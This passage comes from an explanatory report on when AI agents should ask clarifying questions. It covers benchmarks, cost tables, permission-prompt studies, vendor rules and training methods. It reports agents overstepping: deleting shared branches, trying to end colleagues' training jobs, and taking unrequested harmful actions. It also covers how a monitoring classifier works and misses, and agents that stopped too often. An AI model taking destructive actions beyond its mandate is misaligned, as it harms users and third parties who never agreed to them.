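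They then used trained predictors of this kind to build RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. After some of these messages, the user would probably need to clarify or add something, while others needed no further discussion. On average, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five other models asked the expected kind of question in 2% of the cases that called for one, and correctly refrained from asking in 96% of the others.

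A small Llama model behaved as expected in 54% of all cases when a predictor flagged which messages needed a question, compared with 27% for the best model without this help. The small model could evidently ask when told to. The result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a similar predictor had chosen the test messages. It also doesn't show whether the unaided models missed the gaps or noticed them and answered anyway. Su and Cardie's experiments, described earlier, suggest that both happen, since models labelled many questions as ambiguous and then answered them without asking.

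### What would show that models ask too little

A model that rarely asks questions is asking too few only if the questions it skips would have been worth the user's time. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 unclear instructions and its best guess is wrong for 100 of them. Of those wrong guesses, 70 are among the 200 instructions that look riskiest. Each question takes the user 2 minutes to answer.

| Policy | Questions | Wrong guesses | Minutes lost if a wrong guess wastes 10 | Minutes lost if a wrong guess wastes 60 |
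|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Ask about the riskiest 200 | 200 | 30 | 700 | 2,200 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, an agent that never asks does better than one that always asks, even though 100 users get the wrong result. If a mistake wastes an hour, asking about 20% of the instructions is too little. So the same rate can be right for a chatbot and too low for an agent that sends emails. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Guessing may often be reasonable for the rest, but an agent that asks about 1% of its actions could still miss most of the irreversible ones.

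The rate also doesn't show which instructions the agent asks about. An agent that asked its 200 questions about randomly chosen instructions would prevent about 20 of the 100 mistakes, instead of 70.

RIFTS improves on a raw rate by comparing messages that call for a question with messages that don't. But it classifies them by predicting what the user would do next, and a user who replies with more details may still have found the first answer useful. In one message, a user asks what causes tailbone pain, and a model fails if it doesn't ask for clarification. A list of common causes, with advice on when to see a doctor, seems a good answer. Other messages contain code but no request, and a model clearly should ask a question in those cases.

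Human behaviour is an imperfect standard too. When two people responded in the same emotional support conversations, their agreement about where to ask for clarification was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model in the study scored much lower, but a model could differ from one person and still ask at sensible times.

To test directly whether an agent asks too little, researchers would take real instructions on which it would normally guess, and randomly assign it either to go ahead or to ask first. The users would have to be the people who wrote the instructions, since only they know what they meant. Researchers would then compare the quality of the results and the total time users spent answering questions, checking the work and correcting mistakes. If users did better when the agent asked, it had been asking too little about those instructions. Researchers would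 also have to withhold some of the questions the agent normally asks, because it could be asking too little about some instructions and too much about others.

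## What questions cost people, and the rules developers set

In the earlier examples, every question took 2 minutes of the user's time. In practice, the time depends on what the user is doing when the question arrives. Someone watching the agent work can answer "Which Sam?" in a few seconds. Someone writing a budget in another window might lose 2 minutes, and someone who has gone home might not reply until morning.

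### Where the time goes

When an agent asks a question, the user has to read it and decide on an answer. If they were busy with something else, they have to find their place again. The agent may have to wait for the reply, which delays the result. People who are asked questions frequently can also start answering without reading, which makes their answers less reliable.

Reading and answering questions can take less effort than writing instructions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had a language model ask people open-ended questions about their preferences in email validation, content recommendation and moral reasoning. A model then used the answers to predict each person's decisions. These predictions were often more accurate than those based on prompts people had written themselves, or on active learning, in which people label examples the system picks. The interviews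 took comparable or less mental effort than these methods and raised considerations that people had not thought of.

This supports starting a task with a short interview rather than asking the user for a longer prompt. It is weaker evidence about questions in the middle of a task, because the participants had come to describe their preferences and the questions didn't interrupt anything. An agent's user has also already written an instruction, so answering questions adds to that effort instead of replacing it.

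There is much less evidence about how long people take to regain their place. The earlier example assigned 1.5 of the 2 minutes to this only for illustration. The closest figure for current agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. Among business customers who had adopted it, people using auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Anthropic didn't assign people to the mode at random, so those who used it may already have been more productive. The figure also doesn't separate the time people spent on prompts from the time the agent spent waiting for a response.

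Interruptions add up when one person runs several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. If each of four agents asked three questions an hour, he would get one every 5 minutes. If each question took 2 minutes to answer, he would spend 24 minutes of every hour answering questions.

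### When the user has gone home

Suppose an agent starts a report at 18:00, and its user is away from then until 09:00. The agent doesn't know whether the report is for executives or engineers. If it posts a question and stops, it does nothing for 15 hours. If it guesses and has a 20% chance of wasting 4 hours of work, the expected loss is 0.8 hours.

That comparison exaggerates what the user loses, because nobody would have read the report at 3:00 a.m. The user cares about when a correct report is ready. Suppose the agent needs 2 hours to gather facts, which it can do for either audience, and 4 hours to write. If the agent guesses wrong and doesn't disclose its guess, the user won't notice the mistake until 11:00.

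| What the agent does at 18:00 | Ready if the guess is right | Ready if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and stop | 15:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Ask, gather facts, then wait | 13:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Guess silently | 09:00 | 15:00 | 10:12 |
| Ask and continue on a stated assumption | 09:00 | 13:00 | 09:48 |

*The agent works through the night where it can. The first two rows involve no guess, so both outcomes are the same.*

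Asking and continuing gives the best average. Even when the guess is wrong, the report is ready at 13:00, the same time as if the agent had gathered the facts and waited. A wrong guess wastes computing and a little of the user's patience, but no time, because the agent would otherwise have been idle overnight. Asking and continuing is better than guessing silently because the user can see at 09:00 what to correct.

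Posting the question also lets the user reply early. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user checks their phone and answers by 20:00, while the agent is still gathering facts. The chance that the agent writes the wrong report then falls from 20% to 14%, and the average time moves to 09:34. This only works if the agent starts with the part that doesn't depend on the answer.

Laban and colleagues found that an incomplete conversation can lower a model's later performance, so a wrong draft can still do some harm. An agent that learns it guessed wrong may do better to start again from the facts than to revise its draft.

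An irreversible action changes the answer. Suppose the last step emails the report to a client, and sending the wrong version would be as bad as losing 100 hours. Guessing would then lose 20 hours on average, more than the 15 hours lost by sitting idle. Giving the user ten minutes to object was reasonable when they were at their desk, but it is useless when they are asleep. The agent should write the report, leave the email as a draft and wait. If its guess was right, the user only has to check the draft and press send.

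If the client needs the report that evening, waiting also does serious harm. The agent then has to weigh that harm against the harm of acting without an answer, or find someone else who can answer.

Developers can already build agents that keep working after asking a question. OpenAI's guide *Async tool calling* describes how GPT-6 Astra and later models can post a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and call a separate waiting tool when they can't go further. If the question times out, OpenAI advises developers to return an explicit "no answer" so the model can decide what to do next.

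In OpenClaw, a system for running agents, a question asked through the question tool expires after an hour at most, and the agent continues on its best judgement. In the example, the agent would start guessing by 19:00. Guessing is sensible for writing a draft, but a sleeping user has not agreed to anything, so the agent shouldn't treat the expired question as permission to send the email. Anthropic also lets developers have the program shut down when a reply may take too long and resume from a saved session. This saves computing, but the user still has to wait for the work after they reply.

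### Approving without reading

The best measurements of how frequent prompts affect attention come from permission requests. Anthropic built Claude Code to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in a later article, from August 2026, that they accepted 97%.

If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

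Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

An approval this easy to get gives the agent almost no information, and so has little value in the sense used earlier, because users would usually say "yes" whether or not the command was dangerous. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, and 98% of the harmless ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.88%.

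The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that outperformed them. Still, these factors would have to have distorted the result greatly for a 13.6% detection rate to be consistent with effective supervision.

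Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so the difference doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

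### Will people read clarifying questions?

A permission prompt has one answer that lets the work continue, and the user can give it without knowing what the command does. "Which Sam?" can't be answered with "yes", so the user normally has to look at the two names. Someone who approves commands without reading them may still answer this question without reading it.

A list of options can bring back the habit of answering without reading. Under OpenClaw's rules, the agent puts its preferred option first and labels it "(Recommended)". Suppose an agent is 80% sure the user means Sam Lee and lists him first, and half of users click the first name without reading. Those users confirm a guess that is wrong 20% of the time. If the rest answer correctly, the report goes to the wrong Sam 10% of the time. The question is then half as useful as it would be if everyone read it, as in the earlier example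 of unreliable answers.

Listing the names in random order would make this worse. Careless users would pick the wrong Sam half the time, so a quarter of all reports would go to the wrong person, compared with a fifth if the agent never asked. Putting the more likely name first leads to fewer mistakes, but it also makes a careless click look like a confirmation, and an agent that treats the click as certain will be overconfident.

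People seem to pay more attention to some prompts than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Like clarifying questions, plans describe what the agent intends to do for the user, so people may pay more attention to clarifying questions too. However, users may reject more plans because more of the plans are bad. To measure attention, researchers would have to insert a plainly wrong plan, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command.

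Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Clarifying questions are presumably much rarer. If people read less carefully as prompts accumulate, each unnecessary question not only takes time to answer but also makes the next answer worse. The drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study fits this explanation, but measuring how quickly answers to clarifying questions get worse would require an experiment that varied the number of questions.

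Replacing permission prompts with a classifier doesn't answer the agent's clarifying questions. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and undo those edits. An agent that misunderstands a request can therefore finish building the wrong dashboard without anyone stopping it. With fewer prompts to read, the user may have more attention for questions about what they want.

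### What OpenAI tells its models and developers

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, included asking clarifying questions "when necessary". According to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version changed this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The new wording lets the model be open about its doubt without stopping.

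It is also only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, context alone can override a guideline, while overriding a user-level rule takes an explicit instruction from the user or developer. That version gives the example of a model that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants models to work out which actions depend on their assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. It calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

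OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples. A model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

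Infobae also reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. If "user-level" still means what it did in 2025, users and developers can relax the principle only by saying so explicitly.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes further examples from the new version:

- A user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, then requests a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once, and order it if they confirm.
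- If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask.
- Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user.
- A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

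Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples offer more than one reason for the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The examples about sweets illustrate this, since a dozen cupcakes for a class are clearly not an impulse purchase, while a single fondant might well be. A user who orders a dozen cupcakes without saying who they are for would be a harder case.

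OpenAI's advice to developers is more specific, and it has changed more. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a model released in August 2025, offers a prompt for developers who want fewer questions. The prompt tells the model never to stop when it is uncertain and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions. The model should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it for the user after it finishes. The prompt's reason is that "you can always adjust later", which is true of a draft but not of a sent email or a payment.

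In the next paragraph of the guide, OpenAI advises developers to make a shopping agent ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before paying than before searching, and to treat deleting a file more cautiously than searching for text. This simplifies the value-of-information rule by setting a threshold for each tool instead of calculating for each action. A developer who copies only the prompt omits these thresholds. Adding a rule about payments to the copied prompt gives the model conflicting instructions, and OpenAI warns in the same guide that GPT-5 handles contradictory prompts badly.

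The guide also describes how Cursor, a code editor, used GPT-5. Cursor's developers found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. They told it to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan, and to make the changes and let the user accept or reject them. Cursor shows edits as proposals, so the user can correct a wrong guess before accepting the edit.

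The later guides put the exceptions closer to the rule. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers of coding agents to specify when the model should continue and when it should ask for help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested prompts still push the model to keep working, but they tell it to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. They also tell it to stop and clarify if the scope of the task changes significantly, it can't continue, or the user needs to make a decision, and before any irreversible or destructive action.

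This is an improvement on the GPT-5 prompt, which had no exception for irreversible actions, but the model must still judge which decisions the user needs to make. A programmer may not care what an agent calls a new file but care a lot about which database it chooses, and the prompt doesn't explain how to tell these kinds of decisions apart.

### What Anthropic's rules do with vague instructions

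Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution, written mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic accepts that its models don't always behave as its document describes.

Anthropic also enforces rules for Claude Code from outside the model. The auto mode classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Two of the cases in Anthropic's article on building auto mode involve unclear instructions.

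In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In the other, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name, which could belong to someone else. The classifier should block both deletions. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

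The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or search results, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. However, the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or made up its number. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Like the agent, it has difficulty working out what a short instruction covers.

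These rules would lead to different results for the Sam instruction if the agent couldn't find the answer itself.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 persistence prompt | The agent sends the report to the likelier Sam and records its assumption afterwards |
| GPT-6.2 prompts | The agent prepares the email and asks before sending it |
| OpenClaw's question rules | The agent asks, then uses its best judgement if nobody replies |
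| Claude Code's auto mode | The classifier may block an email to Ortiz, who is outside the company, but probably not one to Lee |

*An interpretation of the written rules, not a test of the models.*

### Who bears the risk of a wrong guess

The case for acting by default is that people delegate work so they can do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the feature, says the problem with frequent approvals was that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. An agent that asks about every open detail also returns much of the work to users, who have to make decisions they hoped to avoid. If most guesses are right and the rest are easy to correct, users are better off fixing a few mistakes than answering every question.

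The case for asking is that when an agent guesses, the risk of a misunderstanding falls on the user, who may not know that it guessed, and sometimes on people who never used the agent. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down about two thousand running processes and deleting jobs that were training models on hundreds of processors. The colleagues who owned that work would have had no chance to object.

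A user who weighs only their own time will want the agent to ask too few questions. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong file, which would waste 5 minutes of the user's time and an hour of a colleague's. The user's expected loss is 0.25 minutes, so a 2-minute question seems pointless. Counting the colleague's hour raises the total expected loss to 3.25 minutes, which makes the question worthwhile.

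Asking the user doesn't always protect the colleague, though. The user may not know who owns the job, or may approve the deletion without reading the prompt. When an action could harm a third party, following a fixed rule or checking with that person is often better than asking the user.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the two sides specify which action they mean. OpenAI's newer prompts and Anthropic's classifier both let agents proceed with ordinary reversible work and stop before destructive actions. The harder cases are mistakes that the user could reverse but may not notice, such as a wrong definition of "active customer" in a spreadsheet. In these cases, a guess can replace a question only if the user then checks the result, and the approval figures are a reason to doubt that people check carefully. The agent should therefore state its assumption next to the number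 it affects, where the user will see it, and ask first if a mistake would be hard to find later.

### Letting users choose

Users differ in how much they want to decide, so developers could let them set how often an agent asks. Kai, the engineer with several sessions, chooses a setting for each kind of work, based partly on who would be affected. He uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back and checks each review himself.

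Many users choose much broader settings. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Some of these users presumably understood the risk, but others may have written the rule just to get rid of a prompt, which is why auto mode suspends the broadest rules.

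A single setting for caution would also combine preferences that should be separate. A user may want the agent to ask nothing about file names, ask one question about the audience for a report, and always stop before sending an email outside the company. Spending limits like those in the London example are easier to understand than a scale from "cautious" to "independent", because the user can picture what they allow. But the agent still can't tell from them which hotel the user would like. For long tasks, the agent also needs to know when the user will be back, because an answer could take 2 minutes or all night.

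Some limits should not depend on the user's setting. Auto mode never approves sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company's administrators can also prohibit other actions. These measures protect people who did not choose the setting, but only from the kinds of harm that someone thought to list.

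## Training models to ask better questions

Prompts and settings direct a model's behaviour, but they don't make it better at judging when a question is worthwhile. Developers can try to improve that judgement through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the most. What it learns about asking questions therefore depends on what developers reward.

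### What the reward has to balance

Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed task earns 0, and each question subtracts a fixed penalty. An unclear task succeeds 40% of the time if the agent doesn't ask and 80% if it does. A clear task succeeds 80% of the time either way.

| Penalty per question | Unclear task, no question | Unclear task, one question | Clear task, no question | Clear task, one question | What the model learns |
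|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | To ask about the unclear task, with no reason to refrain on the clear one |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | To ask only about the unclear task |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Never to ask |

*Average reward for each choice.*

Any penalty between 0 and 0.4 trains the model to ask only about the unclear task. A penalty of 0.1 treats a question as equivalent to a 10% chance of failure. That is appropriate if a question takes the user 2 minutes and a failed task wastes 20. If a failed task wastes only 4 minutes, the penalty for the same question should be 0.5, and a model that never asks is behaving correctly. Using one penalty for every task therefore fails to account for the stakes, as does using a single confidence threshold.

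The model must also be able to tell unclear tasks from clear ones. Suppose half the tasks are unclear, the model can't tell which, and asking a question raises success by 20 percentage points on average. The model then learns to ask on every task if the penalty for asking is below 0.2, and on none if it is higher.

### The first methods

Three studies from 2024 trained small models that are now obsolete, but later work uses many of the same ideas.

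Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model on its own best questions. In one example, Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes, wants to know how to prepare for a job interview. The model is given her request but not her profile. GPT-4, which is given both, writes an ideal reply that tells her to check her internet connection because the interview will probably be online. The model then has ten conversations with a second language model that plays Zara, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers keep the conversation after which the original model assigns GPT-4's reply the highest probability. They train the original model on the questions in that conversation and on a reply that the latest version of the model wrote after it, then repeat the process with other tasks and profiles.

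The data combined 550 everyday requests with 110 profiles to make 25,500 pairs, 500 of them for testing. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72% of cases. When the trained model asked the questions but the original model wrote the replies, the win rate never exceeded 57%, so much of the gain came from learning to use the answers rather than from asking better questions.

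Two variations failed. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to reply, and a model trained on GPT-4's ideal replies made up facts about the user, presumably because GPT-4 had used details that never came up in the conversation. The method also didn't penalize questions, and each conversation had a fixed length, so the model couldn't learn whether to ask at all.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried to correct the bias in preference training described earlier, where raters judge a question before seeing what it leads to. Suppose three people ask who won the championship, and each has a different sport in mind. A direct answer satisfies only one of them. To score a clarifying question, the system simulates each person's response and checks whether the model's next answer is the one that person wanted.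 The question wins the comparison if it satisfies all three people, but the direct answer wins if the question does no better. This tie rule acts like a tiny penalty on asking, which discourages pointless questions but never outweighs an improvement.

The researchers trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models on trivia questions people typed into Google. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well answers matched what people wanted, models that always asked scored 33 to 37, or 28 to 31 when their training labels came from an ordinary reward model that looked only at the question. Models that answered directly scored 21 to 25.

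The models had much more trouble learning when to ask. Versions that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on 56 to 61% of the trivia questions, but kept only 27 to 37% of the gain from always asking. The Llama 2 version scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the system asked about the same number of trivia questions, picked at random. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

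In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on the choice between asking and answering. They started with conversations in which the right choice was already known. For each one, Google's Gemini wrote a reply that made the wrong choice, to serve as a bad example. The model being trained then wrote its own reply. If that reply made the wrong choice, it became the new bad example. If it made the right choice, the system simulated the rest of the conversation, and the reply became a good or bad example depending on whether the final answer was correct. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely.

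In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table listed figures for two years. A model trained to imitate the original conversations gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant, then gave the correct figure for 2018.

With only 50 training conversations about such tables, the new method scored 82.2 for choosing between asking and answering, on a measure that weights the two equally. Imitation scored 69.0 and ordinary DPO 59.4. With 250 conversations, the new method's lead over imitation shrank, with scores of 89.6 and 86.9. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 81 and 86 with no training, using ten examples in its prompt. Simulating the rest of the conversation barely affected when the model asked, but it raised the score from 50.1 to 57.2 for answers the model gave after asking a question.

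The other two tests are less informative. On a reading test, the best version of the new method scored 53.3, but a model that never asked would have scored about 47 because about 88% of the questions were clear. On database queries that the researchers had altered to make them ambiguous, even a model trained by imitation on 250 conversations chose correctly 99.8% of the time. The alterations presumably left an easily spotted pattern that real users' unclear requests may lack.

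### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked several turns ahead and applied the approach to writing, coding and maths. To score a reply, their system continues the conversation from that point, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. It does this more than once, scores each complete conversation, and averages the results:

reward = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement rating

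The task score measures the final result, for example whether the code works. The length is the amount of text the user reads and writes, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Another language model rates how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

Suppose that, for the Sam instruction and without the engagement rating, asking "Which Sam?" always leads to a correct email and has a length penalty of 0.1. The question's reward is then 0.9. If the agent sends the report to Lee without asking, the penalty is 0.05, but the email is wrong 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.75. If the question were scored immediately, it would earn nothing for the task because no email would have been sent yet.

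In a real coding example from the paper, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user had not requested. Another first asks about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for immediate correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the system looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

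Looking further ahead generally improved the results but required more computation, so Wu and colleagues recommend looking two turns ahead as a compromise. They trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the same model before training, with and without a prompt that encouraged questions.

| Task | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
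| Code, percentage that passed the tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths, percentage correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

*Results with simulated users, from Wu and colleagues. The last column is the version trained with online DPO.*

The reported average improvement of 18.5% over prompting is relative, and the absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents. The training reward included a similar rating, so this increase mainly shows that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for.

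Wu and colleagues' study with people is better evidence. They recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and took 10.4% less time, a saving of about 3 minutes in a typical half-hour session. Of those who used the trained model, 57% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% for the original.

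Prompting the original model to ask questions made people slower, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model was 15.6% faster than the prompted one, although one user said it also asked for information they had already given.

These conditions favored a model that asks questions. Participants started with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and they had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant. Someone who wanted a quick first draft might have given up after the second question. People writing with a chatbot are also already reading every message, whereas a question from an agent can interrupt a user who has delegated the task and moved on to other work.

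### Counting the user's effort

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases the penalty for a question on how hard it is to answer, because two questions of the same length can require very different amounts of work. "Which Sam?" takes a moment to answer, while "Which function causes the bug?" might take an hour.

Their simulated user has the full version of a request, and the agent receives a vague one. A question is low-effort if the full version contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user thinks about it but has to say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would need to look something up or inspect the code. The reward has three parts:

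- The task earns up to 1, depending on how good the result is.
- The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.
- The agent gains another 0.05 if it follows the user's preferences about how to communicate, such as asking questions only at the start, and loses points for violating them.

The researchers trained Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on web research and on finding which functions in a program need to change.

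| Model | Functions found | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Trained on all three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

*Scores out of 100 on vague coding requests, from Sun and colleagues. A session in which the agent fails without asking doesn't count as low-effort.*

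The model trained only on the task reward found the functions just as well as the one trained on all three rewards, so on this task the extra rewards reduced the burden on users without improving the result. Training raised the average score of Seed-OSS by 16.7 points, which the abstract presents as the average lead over strong models including GPT-5. The average lead over GPT-5 was actually 21.6 points and came mostly from the effort and preference scores.

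The effort reward changed which questions the agent asked. During training, the number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, perhaps because the agent learned to ask questions before it learned which ones to ask. Without the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

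The agent also learned to ask about every vague coding request, up from half, while still seldom asking about precise ones. This looks like the behaviour that a penalty of 0.1 produced in the first example, but the reward doesn't fully explain it. A question about a precise request would usually count as low-effort, because the answer is in the request, so the agent loses nothing by asking it. Some of the simulated users didn't want questions, which may have discouraged the agent from asking. A language model wrote all the vague requests, so the agent may also have learned to recognise their style. Researchers could test this by giving it requests that are written in the same style but leave out nothing important.

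### Prompting, or a separate model that asks

Training a large agent is expensive, and most developers can't retrain a commercial model. They can instead write a better prompt or have a second model handle the questions.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to question the user before a coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from 500 bug reports and measured which gaps hurt the agent's performance most. Error messages and similar details seemed to matter most, perhaps because they show the agent where to look, although the margins of error overlapped.

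Rewarding CLARITI for the agent's success would have required running the agent after every set of questions. The researchers instead scored the questions themselves on four points:

1. Does the report leave the answer out?
2. Is the question specific to this report?
3. Would the full report answer it?
4. Does it ask for the kind of information that helps agents most?

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report |
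|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| CLARITI after learning from examples only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano, prompted | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

*Results on 250 bug reports, from Vijayvargiya and colleagues. The same agent fixed the bugs in every row.*

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information and GPT-5 recovered 69%, a difference of only three bugs. For one bug report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for a screenshot, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", which few people reporting a bug would know.

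CLARITI's questions still weren't very good by its own standard. The full report contained the answer to only about 37% of them, so a typical user would have had to say "I don't know" to roughly two of its three questions. The reward averages over the questions without penalizing their number, so ten good questions score as well as one.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the third score to test its importance, and the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 Nano had the same share and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, so something else must have contributed to the drop, possibly chance differences between training runs.

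A separate model can also decide whether to ask. Zhang and colleagues trained one and compared it with their own model, which made the decision itself. The separate model agreed more often with people about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%), but the answers were slightly worse (23.9 against 24.3). Both results are possible because asking doesn't help if the model can't use the reply, and a model that both decides whether to ask and answers the question can learn where that happens. Prompting a model to reason about whether each question was ambiguous led to worse answers than choosing at random when to ask.

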